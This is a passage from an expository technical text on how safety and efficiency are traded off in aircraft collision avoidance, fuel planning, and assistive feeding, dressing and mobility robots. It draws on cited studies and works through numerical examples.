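where C is the immediate cost and P is the probability that the next state is s′. The computer starts at the moment of possible collision, when the costs are known, and works back one step at a time.

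In a toy example, the height difference between two aircraft is measured in bands, and they collide if they are in the same band when time runs out. In each step without an alert, the difference stays the same with probability ½ and moves one band up or down with probability ¼ each. An alert moves the aircraft one band further apart with probability 0.8, and otherwise changes nothing because the pilot has not reacted. The penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for each step with an alert.

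| Steps left | Same band: wait | Same band: alert | One band apart: wait | One band apart: alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.110 | 0.060 | 0.058 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.0230 | 0.0278 | 0.0162 | 0.0163 |

With one step left and both aircraft in the same band, alerting has an expected penalty of 0.210, which is 0.01 for the alert plus a 0.2 chance of a collision, itself penalised at 1. With two steps left, waiting leads to the same band half the time, with a penalty of 0.210, and to a neighbouring band half the time, with a penalty of 0.010, so the expected penalty of waiting is 0.110. The system should alert with three steps left or fewer. With four left, it should wait, because the aircraft may drift apart on their own and there is still time to act.

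Kochenderfer and colleagues found the same pattern in a simplified version of the real logic. When both aircraft fly level at nearly the same height, it is sometimes best to wait and see which ends up higher. TCAS does not wait in this way, and the finding surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

The full calculation needed up to 10 million states, took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer in 2012 and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X looks up the costs in this table once a second. Because its sensors are imperfect, it averages the costs over the states the aircraft might be in, weighted by their probabilities. This averaging, like one of the simplified car planners, assumes that all uncertainty will vanish one step later, so ACAS X never acts just to gain information.

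### Tuning the costs

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how engineers adjusted the penalties in nine rounds over fifteen months. After each round, they replayed recorded encounters, compared the results with those of TCAS and changed the penalties behind any behaviour they disliked.

Early versions of the system gave fewer alerts than TCAS but instructed more crews to climb or descend. The engineers increased the penalty for alerts and added another that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. After these changes, the system instructed pilots to level off more often, which many of them were about to do anyway.

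The first version also reversed its advice almost five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The engineers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. An infinite penalty acts as a hard constraint, so the final system combines weights with an absolute rule. The rule makes the advice easier to trust, but it also stops the system from reversing again if the intruder changes direction twice.

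By the end, ACAS X had cut the probability of a near collision to 1.48% of what it would be without any system, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. It also issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS. Holland and colleagues put the fall in total alerts at 59% in their summary but 50% in their detailed results, and don't explain the difference. ACAS X strengthened its alerts 6% more often than TCAS because it began with gentler ones.

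How well the ACAS X logic performs depends on the encounters it was built for. An earlier version gave 38% more alerts than TCAS for aircraft approaching parallel runways, because its model did not account for aircraft flying side by side on purpose. A separate table, ACAS Xo, now covers this case.

### What the simulations found

The aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the comparison that the FAA presented before that decision.

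| Measure | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 recorded | 252,656 | 121,267 | −52% |
| Reversals | 293,101 recorded | 1,029 | 556 | −46% |
| Near collisions per 10,000 encounters, first simulated set | 5,956,128 | 2.18 | 1.74 | −20% |
| The same, second set | 75,173,906 | 4.36 | 3.63 | −17% |
| The same, third set | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | −54% |

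ACAS X therefore did better on both goals, but the two results come from different sets of encounters. The recorded encounters include too few near collisions to estimate the collision risk, so the engineers estimated it from simulated ones.

The recorded encounters may somewhat overstate the fall in alerts, because they come from a programme that monitors TCAS alerts. They include many situations where TCAS alerted needlessly, but leave out situations where TCAS did not alert and ACAS X might have. The safety gain on the two large sets is also smaller than the 59% that Holland and colleagues reported five years earlier. The later tuning may have given up some safety for fewer alerts, or the newer encounters may be harder to resolve. The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

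### From approval to everyday use

Before approval, test crews flew 279 scripted encounters with ACAS Xa, and pilots then used it in ordinary airspace across the United States for nine months. Katz and colleagues report that these flights led to changes in the tracking software and in the warnings that precede an alert. The FAA has published a technical standard that lets manufacturers build the system. TCAS, which has been in service for about thirty years, was still the mandatory system in 2025, and in July of that year MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025) described ACAS X as still under development and testing. The evidence for ACAS X therefore comes mostly from simulation.

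Both systems advise the pilot, who flies the manoeuvre and then returns to the planned route. Some newer Airbus aircraft can fly the manoeuvre automatically. Since the Überlingen collision, pilots' procedures have stressed that an alert takes priority over a controller's instruction. Controllers stop giving a crew instructions on separation once it reports that it is responding to an alert.

Neither system can help everywhere. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, D.C., in the first mid-air collision involving a jet airliner in nine years. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS worked as intended. TCAS does not issue instructions to climb or descend close to the ground, where needless alerts would be common and a descent could be fatal.

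### Drones, helicopters and air taxis

Small aircraft often cannot climb fast enough to follow alerts designed for airliners, so the versions for drones, ACAS Xu and ACAS sXu (for smaller drones), also issue alerts to turn. A version for helicopters and air taxis, ACAS Xr, is under development.

Air taxi operators would like their aircraft to stay inside fixed corridors, so Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, tested alerts that only change the aircraft's speed. They chose an acceleration of 0.61 m/s², partly for passenger comfort. At that rate an aircraft needs about 22 seconds to move 152 metres from its expected position, so the system has to alert early. It gave three to four times as many alerts as versions that make the aircraft turn or climb, and left 6 to 69 times as much risk. It also cannot resolve a head-on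 encounter, because slowing down only delays the collision.

For a hovering aircraft, changing speed left 20.9% of the original collision risk, while climbing or descending left 2.8%. The international limit is 18% when the intruder has no collision-avoidance system. In this case, staying on the planned route and keeping passengers comfortable would leave more risk than regulators allow.

Other researchers have tried to replace the table with a neural network that learns from simulated encounters. In *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022) fixed the penalty for a near collision at 1 and used an optimiser to set the penalties for issuing, reversing and ending an alert. Without a penalty for ending an alert, the network could avoid the reversal penalty by cancelling its alert for one step and then advising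 the opposite direction.

### Proofs and counterexamples

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) derives formulas for safe regions, since proving ACAS X safe by checking it directly would mean examining at least half a trillion cases. If an alert keeps the aircraft inside a safe region for every way the pilot might comply, no near collision can follow. Engineers can then examine any alert that fails this test as a potential counterexample to the system's safety.

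Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and the system tells one to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot reacts after 5 seconds and accelerates upwards at 0.25 g. The aircraft reaches that climb rate after another 3.1 seconds and is 100 feet above the intruder 10.6 seconds after the alert. If the intruder starts climbing at 500 feet per minute as soon as the alert sounds, gaining the same 100-foot separation takes 15.8 seconds. An alert 12 seconds before the aircraft would meet is therefore early enough if the intruder stays level, but not if it climbs.

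Earlier proofs assumed the intruder flew in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues allowed it to manoeuvre and proved that the other aircraft can still escape, provided it starts in the right region and the intruder's vertical acceleration stays below a set limit. No proof can guarantee escape from an intruder that is more agile and trying to collide.

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X in a more realistic simulator, using a program that searched for the most probable pilot behaviour that would lead to a near collision. It found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters. In some, the aircraft crossed heights during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the advice sent one of them towards the other. In others, a pilot first moved against the advice. Because the program started from dangerous encounters and then searched for near collisions, the 18% is not a failure rate.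 The team developing ACAS X received the results while it could still change the system.

### Certifying a neural network

A full table of collision-avoidance advice may be too large for the computers on board. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory needed for a reduced table for drones at 4 gigabytes or more, while a recent flight computer has about half a gigabyte. A neural network can store nearly the same advice in much less space, but it makes some errors, which could send an aircraft towards the intruder.

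One solution is to compare the network with the original table at every point and store each mistake in a small second table. In flight, the software checks the second table first and uses the network only if the situation is not listed there.

| | Turning advice | Climbing advice |
|---|---|---|
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the network (MB) | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Size of the list of mistakes (MB) | 1.5 | 221.4 |

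For climbing advice, the list holds roughly 800,000 exceptions and takes up more than 99% of the space. Both versions respond in well under a millisecond on a desktop computer.

The method suits the draft requirements of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which ask developers to show how a network will perform on inputs outside its training data. Statistical arguments for this are usually weak. Christensen and colleagues instead check every possible input, so a poor network makes the list longer without making the advice less accurate.

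This guarantees only that the new system agrees with the old table, including any mistakes in it, and only at the table's grid points. Between those points, the new software uses the nearest one, whereas the original system blends several neighbouring ones. The tests covered simplified versions of ACAS X, and in the turning version both aircraft always flew at the same fixed speed. The real state spaces are about 30 to 10,000 times larger, so a certified version would need much more memory than the tested versions.

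### Fighters that pull up by themselves

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn or concentrate on a target for too long. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control and pulls the aircraft up. The NASA, Air Force and Lockheed Martin engineers who developed it set three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions.

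A fighter's ground-collision system can rank preventing collisions last among its priorities because pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and a needless pull-up could spoil an attack, expose the aircraft to enemy radar or throw it into another aircraft in its formation. Pilots who expect needless pull-ups will switch the system off. Suppose one version prevents 90% of ground collisions and never intervenes needlessly. Another prevents 98% when it is on, but annoys pilots so much that they switch it off on 15% of flights. The second prevents only about 83% overall, and fewer still if pilots switch it off mainly on low, dangerous flights.

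Auto GCAS therefore waits until almost the last moment to act. It repeatedly compares a map of the terrain with the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g, five times the acceleration due to gravity. A fighter diving at 30 degrees at 250 m/s loses about 210 metres of height during the pull-up, plus another 125 metres for every second of delay. A system with an extra three-second margin would act 375 metres higher, in airspace that pilots regularly use. If its position or terrain data are not reliable enough, Auto GCAS does not intervene, in keeping with "do no harm".

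Like other lexicographic orders, this one works only with thresholds, because every pull-up carries some risk of harm. An intervention doesn't count as impeding the pilot if it comes so late that an attentive pilot would already have pulled up.

When the F-35 programme announced in 2019 that it would adopt Auto GCAS, officials credited the system with saving eight pilots in seven F-16 incidents. Later counts exceed ten pilots. A 2016 recording shows a student pilot in Arizona losing consciousness and his F-16 diving at more than 1,000 km/h before Auto GCAS recovered it. These totals rely on judgements about what would have happened without the system, though a case like this one leaves little doubt. The pilot can override the system, and it returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground.

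### Trading time against fuel

Airlines choose an airliner's cruising speed with a single number, the cost index. It is the cost of a minute of flight, such as crew pay and maintenance, divided by the cost of a kilogram of fuel. The flight computer looks for the speed that minimises

fuel + cost index × time

with fuel in kilograms and time in minutes. If a minute costs $32 and fuel costs $0.80 per kilogram, the index is 40, so the airline will burn up to 40 kilograms of fuel to save a minute. The following invented example covers a distance of 2,000 kilometres.

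| Speed (km/h) | Time (min) | Fuel (kg) | Score at index 0 | Score at index 40 | Score at index 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 154 | 5,900 | 5,900 | 12,060 | 18,220 |
| 830 | 145 | 6,100 | 6,100 | 11,900 | 17,700 |
| 870 | 138 | 6,500 | 6,500 | 12,020 | 17,540 |

The best speed rises with the index. If the price of fuel halved to $0.40, the index would double to 80 and the aircraft would fly at the highest of the three speeds, even though each kilogram of fuel would still do the same damage to the climate.

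The formula has no safety term. Speed limits and the margin above a stall are hard constraints, and the computer optimises only within them. The airline normally sets the index and the crew enters it, but pilots can choose another speed, for example in turbulence or when a controller asks them to slow down.

### How much spare fuel to carry

An aircraft has to carry more fuel than it is expected to burn, and carrying the extra weight burns more fuel. If an aircraft burns a share k of its weight per hour, landing with one extra kilogram of fuel after t hours requires e^(kt) extra kilograms at take-off. An airliner that weighs 240 tonnes and burns 6 tonnes an hour uses 2.5% of its weight per hour. On a ten-hour flight, it burns about 280 kilograms of fuel to carry each spare tonne left at landing.

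The basic European rules divide spare fuel by purpose. Contingency fuel covers unexpected winds or detours and is normally 5% of the trip fuel. Alternate fuel takes the aircraft to another airport if it cannot land at its destination. The final reserve is enough for a jet to circle for 30 minutes, but it is not meant to be used. A crew that expects to land with less than this reserve must declare an emergency.

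Airlines can reduce contingency fuel from 5% to 3% if a suitable airport lies along the route. They can also calculate a statistical allowance from their own records. European guidance has given examples in which the contingency fuel must be enough for 99% of flights, or for 90% if the flight is longer than two hours, a suitable airport lies along the route and the destination has two usable runways. This is a chance constraint that allows contingency fuel to fall short on at most 1% or 10% of flights.

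Suppose a ten-hour flight needs 60 tonnes of fuel, and the actual amount varies around the plan with a standard deviation of 600 kilograms. On a normal distribution, the allowances compare as follows:

| Rule | Contingency fuel (kg) | Flights that need more | Fuel burnt to carry it, if unused (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of trip fuel | 3,000 | 1 in 3.5 million | 850 |
| 3% of trip fuel | 1,800 | 1 in 740 | 510 |
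| 99% of flights | 1,400 | 1 in 100 | 400 |
| 90% of flights | 770 | 1 in 10 | 220 |

Moving from 5% to the 99% rule would save about 450 kilograms per flight. Flights that use up their contingency fuel still have the alternate fuel and the final reserve, but they may have to land early to refuel, so the airline mostly risks delay. However, the normal curve understates the probability of rare events, such as a storm that closes several airports, when many aircraft need their reserves at once.

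Software calculates the planned amount of fuel from the route, the weather and past flights. The captain makes the final decision and can order more, and neither the law nor the software requires a statistical reason for doing so.

### Riding another aircraft's wake

An aircraft's wings leave rising air on the outer sides of their wake, and another aircraft flying in this air needs less thrust. In 2001, NASA flew two F/A-18 fighters close together and measured fuel savings of up to 18% for the one behind. In November 2021, Airbus flew two A350 airliners from Toulouse to Montreal with a longer gap of about 3 kilometres. Airbus reported that the flight saved more than 6 tonnes of carbon dioxide, equivalent to about 1.9 tonnes of fuel, and that savings of over 5% are possible on long flights.

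The aircraft flew closer together than usual to get this saving. Controllers normally keep airliners cruising at the same height under radar at least 9 kilometres apart. At 250 m/s, a 3-kilometre gap is 12 seconds of flight. If the leader slowed by 10 m/s and nobody noticed, the follower would catch up in five minutes, which leaves far more time to react than lorries driving 10 metres apart have.

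The wake is a more immediate danger. The air that lifts the follower surrounds a spinning core that can roll an aircraft suddenly, so the follower has to stay near the edge of the wake. Airbus developed software to hold that position while the pilots monitor it. Test crews can measure the fuel saved on a single crossing, but they can't tell from one crossing how often such flights would end in a serious upset.

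## What changes when the robot touches the person it helps?

Airliners stay kilometres apart even when they share a wake, but some assistive robots have to touch the people they help. A feeding robot brings a fork to someone's mouth, a dressing robot pulls a sleeve along an arm, and a walking aid pushes on the wearer's legs. A minimum distance therefore cannot define when these machines are safe, so designers have to limit how hard, how fast and where the machines touch people.

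How much contact a task needs depends partly on what the person can do. Park, Hoshi and colleagues (2019), in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, distinguish passive feeding, where the robot stops outside the mouth and the person leans forward to take the food, from active feeding, where the robot puts the food in the person's mouth. Active feeding suits people who can barely move their heads, but they are the least able to pull away. The robot therefore had arms that gave way when pushed and software that checked several kinds of sensor for anything unusual. Nine people with motor impairments ate with it and generally described it as comfortable and safe.

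A robot that lifts a person has to apply a large force, and if it let go whenever that force passed a limit, it would drop them. Holding up a 60-kilogram person takes about 590 newtons (N). Spread over 1,000 square centimetres of back and thigh, that is a gentle 0.6 N/cm², but the same force through a narrow strap could injure them.

### Two kinds of limit

Factories already have rules for robots that work beside people. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set them out in 2016, and IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, reports that its content is now part of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2. One method, speed and separation monitoring, keeps the robot far enough away to stop before anyone reaches it. In simplified form, the smallest permitted distance is

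S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d_s + C

where v_h is the speed at which the person may approach, v_r is the robot's speed, t_r is its reaction time, t_s is its stopping time and d_s is its stopping distance. C allows for measurement errors and for a hand that reaches into the area before the sensors detect it.

Suppose the person may approach at 1.6 m/s, a usual assumption for walking. The robot moves at 0.5 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3 seconds over 7.5 centimetres, and C is 20 centimetres. The required distance is 97 centimetres. Slowing down reduces it, but even a robot that has almost stopped must stay 36 centimetres away, so it could not bring food to the person's mouth.

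The other method, power and force limiting, permits contact but caps its force and pressure. The caps depend on the body region and on whether the robot traps that part of the body or it can move away. The table gives some of the 2016 values. The last column is calculated, as explained below, for a robot arm with an effective mass of 2 kilograms.

| Body region | Force if trapped (N) | Pressure if trapped (N/cm²) | Force in a brief impact (N) | Highest speed (m/s) |
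|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 110 | no allowance | 0.20, using 65 N |
| Chest | 140 | 120 at the breastbone | 280 | 1.3 |
| Upper arm | 150 | 190 at the shoulder muscle | 300 | 1.6 |
| Thigh | 220 | 250 | 440 | 1.4 |

*Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German statutory accident insurers (DGUV), explains where limits on contact force and pressure come from. Researchers searched the literature for injury data, and a project with the University of Mainz measured the force and pressure at which people begin to feel pain. A limit based on pain offers less protection to someone with a spinal cord injury, who may not feel a strap cutting into a leg.

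These limits were not written for feeding or dressing. Under the 2016 specification, factories are to prevent contact with the face wherever reasonably practicable, but a feeding robot approaches the face at every bite. The current industrial standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes medical and healthcare uses. Personal-care robots have had their own standard, ISO 13482, since 2014. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, takes physical contact into account but excludes medical applications, and was still awaiting approval in June 2026.

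### How a force cap limits speed

When a moving arm hits someone, the body region compresses like a spring until the two move together. If k is the stiffness of that spring, the peak force is

F = v × √(μ × k), where 1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body

The specification models the face as a mass of 4.4 kilograms with a stiffness of 75 N per millimetre. For an arm of 2 kilograms, the reduced mass μ is 1.4 kilograms. A force cap of 65 N then limits the arm's speed to 0.20 m/s, and a heavier arm would have to move more slowly.

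With a fork, the pressure cap matters far more. If four tines touch the skin over a total of one square millimetre, a force of 1 N produces 100 N/cm², close to the limit for the face, and 65 N would produce about 60 times the limit. If the designer caps the force at 1 N, the same formula allows only 3 millimetres per second, so the last 10 centimetres take about half a minute.

A softer tool can recover most of that time. If the fork sits on a spring that gives 2 millimetres per newton, the arm can approach at about 38 millimetres per second and cover the distance in under 3 seconds. The real speed limit would be somewhat lower, because this calculation ignores the fork's mass. A soft mount also makes the robot somewhat worse at picking up food, because it is harder to pierce a carrot with a fork that gives.

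Rounded and padded parts help in a similar way. A draft ISO standard, *Safety of machinery — Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts*, limits the energy of the mildest class of impact to 0.18 joules per square centimetre. If the person cannot move back, a 2-kilogram arm that touches one square centimetre may travel at up to 0.42 m/s. Padding that spreads the contact over four square centimetres doubles this limit to 0.85 m/s. The draft covers the body only up to the shoulders, so it gives no speed limit for a fork approaching a face.

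### Comfort against efficiency in a single bite

Force limits leave many possible routes to the mouth. Belkhale, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer*, wrote the choice between them as a cost function. Efficiency meant how much food ended up in the mouth, with the cost

(volume left after the bite / volume before it)^(1/3)

A bite that takes half the carrot gets a penalty of 0.79, and one that takes seven-eighths gets 0.5. The measure excludes time because movements took between 9 and 17 seconds, depending mainly on how far the arm had to travel.

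Comfort depended on whether the robot stayed inside a cone that widens outwards from the mouth. In simplified form, a part of the robot or food at distance z in front of the mouth and x away from the central line costs

1 − e^(−(x/z)²)

An object 10 centimetres off the line gets a penalty of 0.63 when it is 10 centimetres from the face, but only 0.11 at 30 centimetres. The full version gives a higher penalty to objects above the mouth, because they block the person's view. The planner averages this penalty over the visible parts of the arm, fork and food, then adds comfort, efficiency and path length with chosen weights.

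In more than 500 simulated trajectories with carrots, strawberries, celery and melon, different weights gave these average costs, where lower is better:

| Weights | Comfort cost | Efficiency cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly comfort | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Balanced | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Mostly efficiency | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Path length only | 0.79 | 0.91 |

The balanced setting greatly improves efficiency with almost no loss of comfort. Settings that favour efficiency more strongly are only slightly more efficient and much less comfortable.

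Six people without disabilities, aged 19 to 55, then tried four methods on a real robot: a fixed final position for the food, comfort only, efficiency only, and both together. Each person received carrots in four orientations, twice per method. They rated comfort, ease of biting and safety from 1 to 5, and ranked the methods. A controller took over when the force on the fork went beyond 0.25 N in either direction, and the fork would break away from the gripper under a large force.

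People ranked the combined method above the other three by a statistically significant margin. They also rated it higher than the fixed position for comfort and ease. However, its comfort ratings were not significantly higher than those of either single-goal method, and the comfort-only method did not score significantly higher on comfort than the efficiency-only method. The comfort formula therefore captured only part of what people felt. Belkhale and colleagues suggest that arm jitter, positioning errors and pressure on the mouth from badly oriented food also mattered. The average safety rating was 4 out of 5.

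The study recruited nobody with a motor impairment, because of Covid-19 and safety concerns, and Belkhale and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to people with limited upper-body movement. Participants leaned in when the fork came from below and drew back when it came from above. Someone who cannot do either has to accept the position the robot chooses, so a poor approach could be much worse for them.

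### Meals with disabled users

Later trials tested feeding robots with the people who need them. In March 2025, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues presented *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, which describes tests of a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair or table. Five people with motor impairments and Jonathan Ko, a co-author who is paralysed, each used it to eat a meal in an office, conference room or cafeteria. Ko then ate ten meals with the robot over five days at home.

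The robot stopped moving if it measured a force above 1 N while approaching the face, or above 4 N in most other movements. Pushing the fork into food required a limit of around 50 N. A separate program checked the force sensor and emergency button 60 times a second, and the arm stopped if it received no "all clear" from this program for half a second. Users could set how fast the fork moved near their mouth and how far from their mouth it stopped. They could also pause the robot at any time, choose what it did next or, at home, steer the arm themselves.

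In the first study, the median time per bite ranged from 1 minute to 2 minutes 26 seconds, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. The participant with the slowest time used an earlier, slower version. Users still generally rated the robot above their caregivers for control and independence, and five of the six felt confident that they would stay safe. Ko said of eating this way, "It'll take me 3 times as long, but I'm not going to be frustrated".

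The robot always approached at eye level, whatever settings Ko tried, and poor lighting at home sometimes confused its face detector. He did not want the fork to approach his eyes on its own, so he steered it himself. He found a starting position from which turning one joint brought the fork straight to his mouth. Participants in the bite-transfer study had also disliked approaches close to the face, so this preference probably isn't limited to people without disabilities.

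The extra time mattered less to Ko at dinner than at breakfast, when he felt he should be working. His caregivers sometimes had no time to set up the robot, and he thought it reasonable for them to feed him instead. The trial also depended on researchers who prepared the food, monitored the software and sometimes moved a plate or restarted a program. It shows that the system can feed someone at home with support, but six people and about 15 hours of use are too small a sample to estimate how often a rare failure would hurt someone.

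Other home trials were just as small. In *FEAST* (2025), two people who need help with eating each had three meals with a robot that can feed them, give them drinks and wipe their mouths. Users can ask for changes in ordinary language, and a language model adjusts preset parts of the robot's behaviour instead of writing new movements freely. According to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), the project began with a study of 21 disabled people's needs, and building one system that suits both individual needs and meals in company is still an open problem.

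The timing of a bite also involves a trade-off. A robot that moves in too soon interrupts a conversation, and one that waits too long lets the food get cold. *WAFFLE* (2025) predicted the right moment from wearable sensors and let users set how readily the robot acted on a prediction. When two people with motor impairments tried it at home, one chose the least assertive of five levels and the other the most assertive, so an average setting would have suited neither.

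Changing the tool may improve comfort where changing the movement cannot. *Kiri-Spoon* (2025) presents a spoon that changes shape to hold and release food. The study asked disabled residents of a care home what would make the spoon comfortable, then returned with a finished version. It compared this version with the ordinary spoon on a commercial feeding robot, using the same arm in both conditions.

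Research on dressing has relied more on substitutes for disabled users. For *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025), an occupational therapist pulled a sleeve over the left arms of seven healthy people who held postures typical of muscle stiffness after a stroke. A handheld sensor recorded the therapist's force, and the researchers used these measurements to set limits for detecting a snagged sleeve. A healthy volunteer can relax a bent arm, but a stiff muscle may resist harder when someone pulls, so the same limit could be too high for one patient and stop the robot needlessly with another.

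*Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) measured success as the share of the arm the sleeve covered, and separately asked participants whether the force was appropriate and the process comfortable. Separate measures are useful because a robot could cover the whole arm by pulling harder than the person likes.

### Preferences in the user's own words

Designers can learn a user's preferences by repeatedly asking which of two options is better, much as a planner can learn cost weights from driving. This takes many answers, and how much a user likes a combination of features may not be the sum of how much they like each one. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) gives the example of a user who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but dislikes a fast, silent robot because it is startling.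 Separate weights for speed and silence could not represent this preference.

Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis, with an average age of 45, watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen. They gave their preferences for the robot's speed, how often it announced its actions, and its standoff distance (how far it stays from the person). Each participant used three methods in varying order.

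| Method | What participants did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | chose a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Paired comparison | chose between pairs, up to 153 in total | stopped at 30 min, after about 41 pairs |
| Own words | commented freely on each phase of the task | 6 min 16 s |

At the rate participants managed, all 153 pairs would have taken almost two hours. Commenting freely was much less demanding than comparing pairs on every measure of workload. Free comments took longer than the questionnaire but demanded less mental and physical effort. Their average scores for overall effort and frustration were slightly higher, which Shankar and colleagues attribute to one participant who had just finished the paired comparisons. The questionnaire is therefore still a reasonable choice when a robot has few settings.

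A language model first related the comments to the person's needs, using a framework from occupational therapy, and then wrote a decision tree for each setting, with rules such as "if the robot is approaching the user, keep a large distance". The system repeated this ten times, and a second language model picked the set of trees with the fewest structural faults, such as a branch with no outcome. Two experts found that the trees correctly represented all 42 preferences the first model had inferred. Participants mostly approved of the resulting settings, and three occupational therapists judged that the settings posed no physical or practical risks.

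The second model checked only the form of the rules. A well-formed tree could still make the robot move fast in a narrow kitchen, so safety depended on separate limits on the robot's movements. Participants judged the robot from videos and reviewed the rules without experiencing them. All participants could speak or type. Shankar and colleagues deliberately left out feeding and direct handovers, and did not compare the final behaviour with what the other methods would have produced. The results support asking people to describe in their own words the distance and speed they prefer, but a person's preferences may change once the robot touches them.

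### Sharing the controls of a wheelchair or exoskeleton

With a powered wheelchair, the person and the software can control the same movement at the same time. The simplest way to combine them is to blend their commands:

u = (1 − α) × u_user + α × u_machine

where u is the speed and direction sent to the motors and α, between 0 and 1, is the machine's share. If the user asks for 1.2 m/s, the software for 0.6 m/s and α is 0.5, the chair travels at 0.9 m/s. Many designs raise α when a collision looks likely or when the software is confident about where the user wants to go.

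Averaging two safe commands can produce a dangerous one. If a post stands ahead of a wheelchair, the user may steer left around it while the software steers right, and an equal blend sends the wheelchair into the post. A safety filter avoids this because it changes the user's command only when it is unsafe. The software can also infer the user's goal and help steer toward it, but if it infers the wrong goal, it steers against the user.

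This help slows the user down and limits where they can go. A wheelchair 65 centimetres wide has 7.5 centimetres to spare on each side of an 80-centimetre doorway. If the software requires a margin of 10 centimetres, the chair cannot go through. A margin of 5 centimetres lets it through, but a sensor error of 3 centimetres would use up more than half of that margin. In a crowded corridor 20 metres long, a filter that halves the speed from 1.5 to 0.75 m/s adds 13 seconds. The software may also treat intentional contact as a collision, for example when a user pushes a door open with the footrest.

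An exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves the wearer's limbs, exerts force on the body throughout each step. A common method is to help only when the wearer strays from a planned movement:

torque = K × (angle error − tolerance), or zero if the error is within the tolerance

If K is 1.5 newton metres per degree and the tolerance is 4 degrees, a knee 10 degrees behind the plan receives 9 newton metres of help. A higher K keeps the leg closer to the plan and makes a stumble less likely, but it gives the wearer less control over the step and less reason to use their own muscles.

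If the machine waits half a second to confirm that the wearer has shifted their weight, each step takes 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. With steps of half a metre, crossing an 8-metre road then takes 27 seconds instead of 19. Waiting makes a fall during the step less likely but leaves the person in the road for longer.

Stopping the robot can also be dangerous, because a person whose exoskeleton loses power may collapse. ISO's draft of a new standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has separate clauses for wearable robots on loss of power, excessive assistive force, movement beyond a joint's range and movement out of step with the wearer. The limit on a joint's range has to fit the wearer. If someone's knee stops 15 degrees short of straight, an exoskeleton set for a healthy knee would injure them even if it moved exactly as planned.

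### How much risk may the user choose?

One argument for letting users accept more risk is that adults already choose to ski, eat quickly and use sharp knives. Disability advocates call the right to take reasonable chances the "dignity of risk". Another argument is that a feeding robot mostly endangers its user, whereas an automated car also endangers pedestrians. A robot that is too cautious to use also leaves its owner dependent on a caregiver, who makes mistakes too.

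One objection is that users may not know how large the risk is. Ko could see that a face detector was unreliable and take over, but nobody can judge from ten successful meals whether a force sensor fails once in a thousand meals or once in a million. The choice may also not be fully free, because a person may accept a faster robot when a caregiver is in a hurry or when the only alternative is to go without help. Someone who is competent in the morning may be too tired or confused to judge by evening. And a fast arm or wheelchair can hurt a caregiver or a child who had no part in the choice.

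The trials suggest that people often want control more than speed. Ko accepted slower meals so that he could decide each movement, and he took over from the face detector to avoid a risk. Moving faster near the face would also save little time. If the fork covers the last 10 centimetres at 38 millimetres per second, doubling the speed saves 1.3 seconds of a bite that takes at least a minute. Nanavati and colleagues found that, for the one participant whose meal they timed by stage, picking up food and moving to the mouth took the most time. These stages combine sensing, planning and movement, so designers could save far more time with faster computing and more reliable forks than by relaxing a force limit.

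This supports letting users choose some settings but not others. They can reasonably choose the timing of bites, the approach direction, the notifications, the stopping distance and the speed up to a maximum. The maximum speed should stay fixed, as should the force and pressure caps near the eyes and throat, the emergency stop and the checks for failed sensors, because a user gains little from relaxing them and could suffer permanent harm. The fixed limits can differ between users, so a therapist could set a lower force limit for someone with fragile bones or no feeling in their legs, who could then adjust their own settings within that limit.

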